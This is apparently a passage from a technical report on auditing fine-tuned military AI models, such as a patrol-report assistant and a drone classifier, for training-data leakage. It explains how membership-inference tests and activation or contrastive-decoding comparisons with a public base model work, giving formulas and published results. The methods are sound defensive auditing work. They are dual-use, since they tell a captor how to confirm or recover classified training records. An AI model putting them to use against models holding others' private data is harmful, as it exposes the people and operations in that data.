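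### Results by dataset and model

Ilić and colleagues compared the tests on news summaries (AG News), encyclopedia articles (WikiText) and BBC-style news prose (XSum). They used full fine-tuning for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and LoRA for GPT-J (6 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). For each combination of model and dataset, they used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all exactly 128 tokens long, and trained for three passes. To avoid testing a badly overfitted model, they kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation text. The table gives the percentage of members that each test detected at a 1% false-positive rate, with a final column for EZ-MIA at 0.1%.

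| Dataset and model | Loss only | Base-referenced loss | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA | EZ-MIA at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| WikiText, GPT-J | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| WikiText, Llama-2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| AG News, GPT-J | 2.1 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 42.6 | 5.7 |
| AG News, Llama-2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 46.7 | 14.6 |
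| XSum, GPT-2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 31.4 | 82.6 | 33.1 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 1.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 5.4 |
| XSum, Llama-2 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.3 |

EZ-MIA detected the most members in every row. Its average at 1% was 37%, against 14% for SPV-MIA. SPV-MIA had a slightly higher AUC in one case, WikiText with Llama-2. The table does not show that larger models leak less, because the larger models were also fine-tuned in a different way.

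Fu and colleagues reported that their own test, SPV-MIA, detected 67.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on WikiText with GPT-2. Ilić and colleagues ran the released SPV-MIA code on the same dataset and model and detected 17.5%. Fu and colleagues had trained with LoRA for up to ten passes, while Ilić and colleagues used full fine-tuning for three. Detection rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which test is stronger, and a developer should run the candidate tests on the model that will be fielded.

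The type of text also makes a large difference. On abstracts and papers from PubMed, a medical database, EZ-MIA detected between 4.6% and 46.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the model. On emails from the energy company Enron, it detected at most 3.4%, even though its AUC reached 0.886. A few non-members must have scored very high and raised the cut-off. Forwarded and quoted messages might explain this, since an email outside the training set can repeat text from one inside it, but the paper does not test this. Military message traffic is full of forwarded text, so a developer who sees a high AUC with low detection should check the highest-scoring non-members before treating the result as reassuring.

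Larger training sets made individual records harder to recognise. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and WikiText, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training records to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The invented assistant's set of 12,000 patrol reports is close in size to the smallest of these, where records were easiest to recognise.

### Results during training

Training records can be detected early in fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL on XSum with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, running EZ-MIA after each pass over the data. After one pass, the AUC was 0.895 and the test detected 54.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. After three passes, the AUC was 0.957 and detection was 90.2%. AUC rose as the gap between the model's loss on training text and its loss on new text widened.

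Training for a single pass therefore would not have made that model safe. A developer can save a copy of the model after each pass and run the test on every copy to see how much extra leakage comes with each gain in performance. The experiment made only three measurements on one model, which is too few to predict how leakage would grow over the laptop assistant's five passes, so the developer has to measure it.

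### Where EZ-MIA fails

The researchers also examined the test's mistakes on GPT-2-XL, this time with records of any length and a 10% false-positive rate. The members it missed averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all members. On average, the fine-tuned model predicted these records worse than the base model did, with a shift of −0.15 compared with +0.30 for all members. Training on the rest of the data had apparently outweighed training on these records.

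The non-members wrongly flagged as members were short, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for non-members overall. The base model happened to predict them badly, so even general learning produced a large upward shift. Short records also have few error positions (46 on average in this group, against 189), so a few tokens can decide the score.

Patrol reports vary in length far more than the 128-token passages in the main experiments. With a single cut-off, short contact reports could cause most of the false alarms and hide the detection rate for the other records. The developer should group the records by length and set a separate cut-off for each group, as a competent captor would.

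### A trained test that a captor can download

EZ-MIA's results at strict cut-offs are not always stable. In a second paper, *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, the same group (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) tested it again on GPT-2 and WikiText. The AUC was 0.971, close to the earlier 0.984, but detection at the 1% cut-off fell from 66.3% to 5.8%. On AG News and XSum, detection stayed close to the earlier results. The second paper used half the learning rate. It also tested on about 500 non-members instead of 10,000, so its 1% cut-off depended on about five records. It is unclear how much of the fall each difference explains. Detection on WikiText was also under 10% for the other six models of the same general type, so bad luck with one model is an unlikely cause.

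The paper's own test, LT-MIA, replaces the hand-written score with a small trained classifier. For each token, the classifier uses 154 numbers from the two models, including both losses, their difference, and how each model ranks the other's most probable tokens. The researchers trained it on 30 combinations of model and dataset with known members, then applied it to new models and datasets. Across seven new standard transformer models, it detected 37.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA and 5.6% for the plain comparison.

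A captor can use LT-MIA without training anything, because the finished classifier is public. It was weaker than EZ-MIA in some cases. For GPT-2 on XSum, for example, LT-MIA detected 75.6% of members and EZ-MIA detected 86.8%. The developer should run both tests, along with the plain comparison, and judge the model by whichever detects the most members. All three depend on the base model being the right reference for the text, which the next section examines.

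### The same approach in diffusion language models

Most language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead fills in masked tokens anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. A tester must choose which tokens to mask, and the choice affects the result. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same records under 100 random sets of masks. A record's score typically varied by about 0.10 as the masks changed, while the average difference between records in the fine-tuning data and records outside it was only about 0.06. Their test, SAMA, combines results from 16 sets of masks and counts how often the base model has a higher loss than the fine-tuned model, ignoring the size of the difference.

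JUMP chooses the masks more carefully. Jun and No found that the difference between members and non-members was largest where the base model was least confident of the correct token. Their test works in four steps:

1. Use the base model to find the 64 tokens in the record that it is least sure about.
2. Mask all 64 together and have both models fill them in.
3. For each token, subtract the base model's log probability from the fine-tuned model's, and cap the result at log 1.5 (about 0.405) in either direction.
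4. Average the 64 capped values.

The cap stops a few extreme tokens from deciding the score. With the earlier shifts of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, it would reduce the first two to 0.405 and give an average of 0.14. EZ-MIA selects tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, while JUMP selects tokens that the base model finds hard, but both measure the effect of training where it could be largest.

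Jun and No fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on 1,000 documents from each of six collections. JUMP's average AUC was 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream, compared with 0.819 and 0.851 for SAMA. At a 1% false-positive rate on LLaDA, JUMP detected an average of 47% of the fine-tuning records, compared with 26% for SAMA. JUMP needed three runs of a model per record, while SAMA needed 32.

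They also built a version for a captor who doesn't have the base model. Its average AUC was 0.609 on LLaDA and 0.638 on Dream. The two versions score tokens differently, so the base model may not account for the whole gap, but the gap still roughly indicates how much a public base model helps the captor.

### Fine-tuned image classifiers and object detectors

A brief search found no published membership test that uses the public base model as the reference for a fine-tuned image classifier or object detector. The search did not cover work on aerial imagery or on how a vision model's internal features change during fine-tuning. This report therefore has no detection rates for the drone classifier to compare with those for language models.

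One difficulty is that the base model often has no comparable output. A classifier's loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Once a developer has replaced the final layer, the two models predict different classes, and the base model gives no probability for "self-propelled howitzer" unless that was already one of its classes. Giving the base model a new final layer with all its weights at zero does not help, because each of the drone's eight target classes then gets a probability of 1/8. The base loss is therefore log 8, or about 2.08, for every image, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking the same as under loss alone.

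The test also has far less model output to use for an image than for text. A language model gives a probability for each of several hundred tokens in a patrol report, but an image classifier gives only one set of class probabilities for a frame. A detector gives more, because it also predicts where each object is. A public detector can already locate vehicles before the military training, so the developer could compare how accurately it and the fine-tuned model draw boxes around them, but the search found no measurement of this either.

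Other tests of fine-tuned vision models have mostly used shadow models, which are extra models that the tester trains in the same way as the target, on data where membership is known. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* on image classifiers that started from pretrained models, and reached an AUC of 0.95 in one case.

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, compared eight tests on two fine-tuned image models. In most experiments the strongest was LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, and its results levelled off at about 64 shadow models. To apply it to the drone classifier, the developer would fine-tune 64 copies of the public base model, each on a random half of the available flights. Every frame is then in the training data of about 32 copies and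 absent from the other 32 or so. For each copy, the developer records

c = log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the copy gives to the frame's correct class. The developer fits one bell curve to the values from copies that trained on the frame and another to the values from copies that did not, then checks which curve better fits the value from the model to be fielded.

Suppose the first curve is centred on 4.0 and the second on 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model to be fielded gives 3.8. At 3.8, the first curve is about five times (e^1.6) as high as the second, so the frame looks like a member. The developer uses this ratio as the frame's score and sets the cut-off on held-back flights as before.

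A public base model helps the captor here too, because the captor's shadow models can start from the same weights. The captor would still need a lot of similar imagery and a good guess at the training settings. The developer already has the imagery and knows the settings, so its LiRA results probably overstate what most captors could achieve.

Bai and colleagues found that most tests weakened as the number of training images per class grew. Rare target classes may therefore be the most exposed, so the developer should report results for each class separately. Bai and colleagues also found that the strongest tests did about equally well whether fine-tuning changed only the final layer, added small adapters or changed every weight. That result comes from one type of model and a standard set of small images, so it may not hold for drone footage.

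There is less evidence on object detectors. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew each model's predicted boxes on an empty image and trained a classifier to tell from the drawing whether the original picture had been in the training set. They report that the method worked on both main types of detector, but they did not compare each model with its base model.

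Some newer systems combine images and language. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) again used shadow models, this time to test whether particular data had been used in the final stage of training such systems. If a vision-language model answers in text, the developer can also compute the base-referenced score on the tokens of a known answer, because both the base and fine-tuned models assign probabilities to those tokens. A high score could mean that the model has memorised the caption but not the picture. Scoring the same caption with a different image would help to show whether it has memorised the picture too.

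## Check the choice of reference model and the errors in the test

Using the base model as a reference usually makes a membership test stronger, but it can also make it weaker. The developer should score the same members and non-members with and without the base model, then compare both the AUC and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, because the base model can improve one and worsen the other.

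A small difference may be due to chance. The developer can randomly resample the test records 1,000 times and recompute the difference each time. If the base model helps in 600 resamples and hurts in 400, the test does not establish whether it helps or hurts overall.

Running the test with the fine-tuned model as its own reference is also a useful check. Every difference is then zero, so the AUC has to be 0.5, which is what Ilić and colleagues got. Any other result means the code has a mistake.

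### Six scores with and without the base model

Ran and colleagues made this comparison for six scores. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B on news articles (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They trained for three passes over 10,000 records from each source, or 8,000 for MedQA, and then tested 512 random members against 512 random non-members from the same source.

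Loss is the simplest of the six scores. The neighbourhood score compares a record's loss with the average loss of reworded copies, and MoPe compares it with the average loss after adding random noise to the model's weights. The gradient score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the model's internal representation of the input. This sensitivity tends to be lower for members.

Min-K% averages the log probabilities of a record's least probable tokens, for instance the lowest 20%, because a record from the training data should contain fewer big surprises. Min-K%++ also takes into account how the model rated the alternatives to each token:

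zₜ = [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ] / σₜ

Here μₜ is the average log probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities, and σₜ is the standard deviation. If the four words in the earlier textbook example ("all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08) were the whole vocabulary, μ would be −1.21 and σ would be 0.53. The word "that" would have a z value of (−2.53 + 1.21) / 0.53, or about −2.5, and "all" would have one of about +0.7. The record's score is the average of its lowest z values, and a higher score suggests that the record is a member.

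The signs in the paper's printed formulas are inconsistent. With consistent signs, the base-referenced loss score is the fall in loss, L_base − L_ft, as in the previous section. The base-referenced Min-K%++ score is the rise in the average z value from the base model to the fine-tuned model. The table gives the AUC for Llama-2, first without the base model as a reference and then with it.

| Score | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
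|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
| Min-K% | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |
| MoPe | 0.635 → 0.731 | 0.508 → 0.561 | 0.560 → 0.640 |
| Gradient | 0.650 → 0.679 | 0.567 → 0.588 | 0.624 → 0.613 |

Using the base model as the reference raised the AUC in 17 of these 18 cases, and in 46 of 54 across all three models. Six of the eight decreases involved the gradient score. The decreases were small, at most 0.024, and an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016 with 512 members and 512 non-members. *SOFT* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a fully fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on seven datasets, where tests with a reference model usually did best.

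Ran and colleagues report only AUC, so their results do not show whether the base model helps at strict cut-offs, where a captor would most need it.

### Cases where the base model weakens the test

The evidence at strict cut-offs is mixed. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of three models for two passes over the data. Their datasets were news articles with summaries (CNN-DM), patients' questions with doctors' answers (HealthcareMagic) and medical instructions with responses (MedInstruct). They tested 500 members against 500 non-members. The table compares loss alone with the base-referenced loss.

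| Model and dataset | AUC, without → with base | Detection at 1% false positives, without → with base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, CNN-DM | 0.929 → 0.925 | 8.8% → 35.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HealthcareMagic | 0.770 → 0.796 | 4.2% → 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MedInstruct | 0.907 → 0.885 | 26.6% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CNN-DM | 0.885 → 0.871 | 3.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HealthcareMagic | 0.708 → 0.736 | 2.8% → 2.6% |
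| Llama-3.2-3B, MedInstruct | 0.904 → 0.878 | 25.6% → 8.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, CNN-DM | 0.851 → 0.856 | 2.0% → 19.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, HealthcareMagic | 0.701 → 0.717 | 2.0% → 1.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, MedInstruct | 0.849 → 0.871 | 16.8% → 24.4% |

On CNN-DM, using the base model as the reference hardly changed the AUC but raised detection at least fourfold. On HealthcareMagic, it raised the AUC slightly but lowered detection. The HealthcareMagic drops could be chance, because there were only 500 non-members and the largest drop was from 21 detected members to 9. The MedInstruct drops are less likely to be chance, because the number of detected members for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 133 to 39. But the base model helped with Pythia on MedInstruct, so a developer cannot predict the effect from the type of text.

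Lu and colleagues' own test does not use the base model. It relies on a model having little left to learn from a record it has already trained on. When they gave a fine-tuned model extra training on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members. In-context probing imitates this extra training with a prompt. In one version, the tester puts a masked or reworded copy of the record's response in front of the record and measures how far the loss falls. The tester repeats this with several copies and keeps the largest fall. A small value suggests that the record is a member.

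For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this version detected 51.8% of members on CNN-DM, 32.6% on MedInstruct and 17.2% on HealthcareMagic, all higher than the rates for loss with or without the base model. It did less well on Pythia, which is worse at learning from examples in a prompt. A captor with the weights could run the extra training itself instead of imitating it.

### Why subtracting the base loss can hurt

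Much of what a model learns in fine-tuning applies to both members and non-members. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, using Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so the fall for non-members was about 84% as large. The biggest falls were on terms common throughout the dataset and were almost the same size in both groups.

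A few such terms can dominate a record's average. Suppose the loss on five tokens in a non-member falls by 6.0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. The first fall may be so large because that token is a standard report heading. The average fall is 1.0. A member with falls of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6 averages only 0.4, so comparing averages ranks the non-member higher. The window-based test adds up the falls in each short run of neighbouring tokens and counts how many totals are positive. With runs of two tokens, the non-member gets one out of four and the member gets four out of four. Across eleven datasets, the window-based test raised average detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 5.2%, for the strongest earlier test, to 14.6%.

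Heavy overfitting can also make the base model unhelpful as a reference. Ran and colleagues continued training for ten passes, and on OAsst the scores without the base model overtook those with it as overfitting grew. Suppose long training has pushed the loss on every member down to about 0.1, while non-members remain near 2. A cut-off on loss alone separates the groups perfectly. Ranking by the fall in loss from the base model can put a non-member above a member, because a member that started at 1.5 falls by only 1.4, while a non-member that went from 4.5 to 2.0 falls by 2.5. The developer of the drone classifier made thirty passes over its data, so it should allow for this problem in any test that uses a reference.

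Some fine-tuning records may already have been in the base model's pretraining data. If so, their loss was low before fine-tuning and had little room to fall, so comparing the two models' losses can miss them. This could affect a model trained on public doctrine, but should not affect classified patrol reports. Pretraining can also make a non-member look like a member when the test uses loss alone. Comparing with the base model helps here, because its loss on that record is low too. This may partly explain why the comparison helped so much on CNN-DM, since news articles are widely copied on the web, but Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation. When they replaced growing shares of Pythia's non-members with text from its pretraining data, in-context probing became only slightly less accurate.

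### What a captor can use instead of the exact base model

A captor who cannot identify the exact base model can try a related one. The table compares the results. The GPT-2-XL rows come from Ilić and colleagues, who used EZ-MIA on news text. The others come from *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), which describes a test that focuses on low-confidence tokens and applies it to clinical notes.

| Fine-tuned model | Reference used instead of the exact base | AUC with the exact base | AUC with the substitute |
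|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | The same base, fine-tuned on encyclopedia text | 0.895 | 0.864 |
| GPT-2-XL | DistilGPT-2, a much smaller relative | 0.895 | 0.789 |
| GPT-2-XL | A model with random weights | 0.895 | 0.591 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, from the previous generation | 0.884 | 0.872 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | 0.698 | 0.667 |

A reference model closely related to the exact base keeps most of the AUC but can lose more detection at strict cut-offs. With the older Qwen model as the reference, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 38.4% to 27.7%. For GPT-2, it hardly changed, from 5.2% with the exact base to 5.4% with DistilGPT-2.

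Results for diffusion language models are similar. Chen and colleagues ran SAMA against a fine-tuned LLaDA model with three different references. An instruction-tuned LLaDA did almost as well as the exact base. Dream, which has a different architecture and tokeniser, did much worse but still beat tests with no reference. So even if the developer of the laptop assistant managed to keep the base model's name secret, this would give only limited protection.

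A captor can also train a reference model. Ran and colleagues tried this on AG News, both by fine-tuning a fresh copy of each base model on a different collection of news and by using the self-prompting method from SPV-MIA. Both kinds of reference improved several scores, but were generally less effective than the untouched base model and lowered the AUC of Min-K%++.

Lu and colleagues got a different result by training their reference model, Qwen3-0.6B, on held-out records from the same dataset as the fine-tuning data. Qwen3-0.6B is small and comes from a different family than any of their targets, but it gave a higher AUC than the true base model in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and higher detection at 1% in six. On CNN-DM with Pythia, detection rose from 19.1% to 39.0%. The likely reason is that this reference had learned the format and vocabulary of the data but had not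 seen the members, so subtracting its loss removed more of what members and non-members share. Ran and colleagues' news collection came from a different publisher, so a reference trained on it would have removed less.

A captor would need a large stock of similar records to do the same, such as a seized archive of patrol reports from a neighbouring unit. The developer already has such records. It could use 1,000 of the 2,000 reports held back for the laptop assistant to fine-tune a second copy of the base model as an extra reference, and keep the other 1,000 as non-members. This leaves half as many records for setting the cut-off, so the developer should also report the ordinary comparison with the base model on all 2,000.

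### Test records that differ in more than membership

The earlier example of spring and June reports showed how the effect of a poor split can be mistaken for memorisation. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data, where an attack looked stronger than it was when the non-members came from a shifted distribution. Lu and colleagues checked their own split with a classifier that saw only which words each record contained. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, so the words alone barely distinguished members from non-members.

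Image benchmarks have the same problem. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a small classifier that separated members from non-members better than most published membership tests. It was trained on 300 benchmark images and used no output from the model under test. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the text and image benchmarks it examines.

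The drone classifier's training flights might all have taken place in summer and the held-back flights over snow. The developer can check for such differences with two methods from *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025). One compares how often each target class appears in the two groups. The other passes every frame through a general-purpose vision model and trains a simple classifier on that model's internal features to tell the groups apart.

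Another check is to run the membership test on a model trained on neither group. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a blind baseline and counts only the accuracy above it as evidence of leakage. The second model trained on 1,000 held-back reports also works, because its training data included neither the members nor the remaining non-members. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.62 while the model to be fielded gets 0.80, part of the 0.80 comes from differences between the two groups of reports.

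A supplier that trained on every report it had cannot make a matched split afterwards. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which uses whatever non-members are available to learn how the test score depends on a record's content, then estimates the scores non-members would have if they resembled the training data. This is less reliable than holding records back, because the relationship may not hold for the training data.

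Near-duplicates usually make a model look safer than it is, as in the earlier case of two soldiers reporting on one patrol. *SOFT* filters its test records by their overlap in 13-grams, which are runs of 13 words or tokens. On patrol reports, the developer should remove the standard form wording before applying such a filter, or the filter will match almost every report. Too strict a filter leaves only unusual non-members, which creates a new difference between the groups, so it is best to report results with and without the filter.

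### When a low score means a weak test

A low detection rate may only show that the test was weak. Ran and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried a single attack and found LoRA fine-tuning invulnerable to membership inference. In their experiments on MedQA, loss alone gave an AUC of 0.600 for Llama-2, while Min-K%++ with the base model gave 0.775. Similarly, in the HealthcareMagic results, in-context probing detected many members that comparison with the base model missed.

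The developer can check that a test works by running it on a model that should leak badly, such as a spare copy of the laptop assistant trained for far too long. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, the best AUC approached 1 after ten passes over the fine-tuning data, especially for Llama-2. If the test finds almost no leakage in the overtrained copy, the test is probably faulty.

Trying many tests and keeping the best result creates a smaller error in the other direction, because a test may do well by luck. The developer can avoid this by choosing the test on half of the records and measuring its detection rate on the other half.

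An average over all members can also hide a badly exposed group. Lu and colleagues divided a training set into ten parts and trained on them in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate, the later parts were easier to detect because less training followed to overwrite their effect. With a learning rate that rose and then declined, the most exposed records were in earlier parts. If the developer adds the newest patrol reports at the end of training, it should report their detection rate separately.

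### How many flagged documents would be members

A captor also needs to know how many of the flagged documents were really in the training data. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidate documents, of which 100 are members, a stricter cut-off that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members would give about 9.9 false alarms. Ilić and colleagues measured detection rates of 98.1% and 4.3% at this cut-off for the same model fine-tuned by two methods.

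- At 98.1%, the captor flags about 98 members along with the 9.9 non-members, so 98.1 / (98.1 + 9.9), or about 91%, of the flags are correct.
- At 4.3%, the captor flags about four members, so 4.3 / (4.3 + 9.9), or about 30%, are correct.

In general, with m members among N candidates, a detection rate T and a false-positive rate F, the share of correct flags is

mT / [mT + (N − m)F]

The table shows how the result changes with the number of members among the 10,000 candidates.

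| Members among 10,000 candidates | Correct flags at 98.1% detection | Correct flags at 4.3% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | 91% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 83% |

A captor can therefore gain a lot by choosing better candidates, for example by testing only documents that its headquarters knows were stolen. Even at 30% precision, roughly four of the about 14 documents flagged by the test are members, compared with one in a hundred candidates before the test. Analysts could check such a short list against other intelligence.

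These percentages depend on a false-positive rate that is hard to measure. With 2,000 held-back reports, a 0.1% cut-off wrongly flags two of them, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.36%. If it were 0.3%, only 77% of flags would be correct at a detection rate of 98.1%, and only 13% at a detection rate of 4.3%. The developer should report this range with the headline figure. It should not treat a high false-positive rate as protection, because a captor with more non-member reports can set a better cut-off.

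## Test what text can be recovered from differences in outputs and activations

Membership tests work only on records that the tester already has. A captor with no patrol reports can instead give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same input, and look for subjects, names and phrases that fine-tuning made more likely. Researchers built several methods of this kind to audit models whose training data they could not see. Depending on the method, the result is a topic, a list of words, a one-line summary or whole passages. The developer should run these methods too, and can check the results against the training data.

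### Activation differences

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. Such a list is called an activation, and it encodes information about the token and the text before it. A fine-tuned model normally has the same layers as its base model, so a tester can run both on the same text and subtract:

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)

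Here hⱼ is the activation for the token in position j at one chosen layer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) computed these differences at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, then averaged them at each position.

The average is useful because the passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the differences for three passages were (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0). The changes in the second number cancel out because their direction depended on the passage. The first number rose by about 1 every time, so fine-tuning shifted it whatever the text was about.

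An average difference is a list of numbers, and researchers can interpret it with a technique called Patchscope. Patchscope puts the list in place of the model's own activation at the last token of a prompt made of repeated words, then records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary". Researchers can also use steering, which adds a multiple of the average difference to the model's activations while it writes. When they steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a document about a cake-baking method.

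The researchers tested 33 models with known training, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models trained on bad medical or financial advice and models trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. To see how much an investigator could learn, they gave the token lists and steered text to an AI agent based on GPT-5. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 meant the agent had found the topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

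| What the agent could use | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and five prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Fifty prompts to both models, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences therefore revealed the general subject much more often than the details. A captor would learn little from the subject of the laptop assistant's training data, because anyone who switches the assistant on can see that it is about patrols. The subject matters more when it is secret. If a general logistics assistant had been trained on thousands of documents about one bridge, the name of the bridge could reveal a planned crossing.

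### Why the trace survives comparison with an earlier version

Developers often publish two versions of a model, one straight from pretraining and one trained further for chat. The models in these experiments started from chat versions. Minder and colleagues also compared some of them with the pretrained versions, so the difference included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts. They did this for five topics on each of two models. The trace was weaker, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly.

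The likely reason is that chat training covers many subjects, while every false-fact document covered the same one. A model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context. Chat training doesn't reward this kind of bias, and it left little or no trace when the researchers tested it separately. The false-fact training also came last.

They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's along the direction of the average difference, leaving everything else unchanged. In all three models they tried, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping the model predict them. In two of the three, it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so the shift had been hurting predictions there, as we would expect from overfitting to a single subject. In the third model, fine-tuning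 had changed the activations so much that replacing them along almost any direction caused damage.

A captor who finds only an earlier release of the right base model could therefore still learn what the military training was about. More varied training data should leave a weaker trace. For example, vision-language models adapted to a broader field had fainter traces, which the researchers could only partly detect.

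### Contrastive decoding diffing

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compared the models' output probabilities instead of their activations. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, uses both models to write a passage one token at a time. At each step, every candidate token v gets a score:

score(v) = (1 + β) log p_ft(v) − β log p_base(v)

Both probabilities depend on the text so far. The weight β sets how strongly the method favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. When β is 0, the base model drops out and the fine-tuned model writes normally. When β is 1, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to p_ft² / p_base, as in this invented step:

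| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the fine-tuned model | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability under the base model | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| p_ft² / p_base | 4.0 | 0.3 |

B is more likely than A under the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning didn't change B's probability. It made A twenty times as likely, so A gets the higher score. If these were the only two candidates, the method would choose A 93% of the time, compared with 40% for the fine-tuned model alone.

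Dividing by very small base probabilities can give nonsense tokens the highest scores. A third token with a probability of 0.02 under the fine-tuned model and 0.00001 under the base model would score 40, higher than both A and B. The method therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice. In the example, the cut-off is 0.03, which excludes the third token.

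The researchers also left out the markers that prompt a chat model to answer a user, so that it would continue a text instead. They started each passage with either nothing or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". These openings suggest no subject, so the tester does not need to guess what the training data was about.

### Results on 20 pairs of model and topic

Brzozowski and colleagues used LoRA files from the activation study. These covered five false-fact topics on each of four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for 20 pairs in total. For each pair, the method generated 50 passages of up to 300 tokens. A language model summarised the passages in one description, which a grader scored three times. A description that gave only the topic could score no more than 2. A score of 4 required two to four specific facts, such as names or numbers, and a 5 required at least five.

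The mean score was at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs. Under the same rules, the activation method averaged 2.42 across all 20. Contrastive decoding scored higher on 18 pairs and tied on one, and both methods failed on the cake-baking model with 32 billion parameters. (The paper's text counts 19 wins, but its table shows a tie on Roman concrete with Qwen3-1.7B.)

One set of training documents claimed that US government advisers had voted 12–0 to recommend a drug called Relyvrio. Contrastive decoding of the smallest model trained on these documents recovered the drug's name, the vote, and claims of a 37% reduction in patients' decline and 6.2 months of extra survival. The activation method revealed only that the training data was about medicine and drug regulation.

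The scores depend partly on the model that writes the description. When the researchers used a different one, all 20 pairs reached a mean of 4, so the summarising probably caused some of the earlier failures. The grading also allowed invented details as long as the main facts were right, so a high score does not show how much of the recovered text was false. A captor would need another way to separate true details from false ones, perhaps membership scores.

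The method is fast enough for a developer to run on every saved copy of a model. It took an average of 17 seconds per pair for the three smaller models and 91 seconds for the largest, including grading, on one NVIDIA H100.

The method also works without reading the weights file, as long as the tester can get full token probabilities from both models. This affects the inventory because, even if the weights are encrypted, the developer should assume that a captor could run the method when the software on a logged-in laptop outputs full probabilities.

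### What the base model contributes

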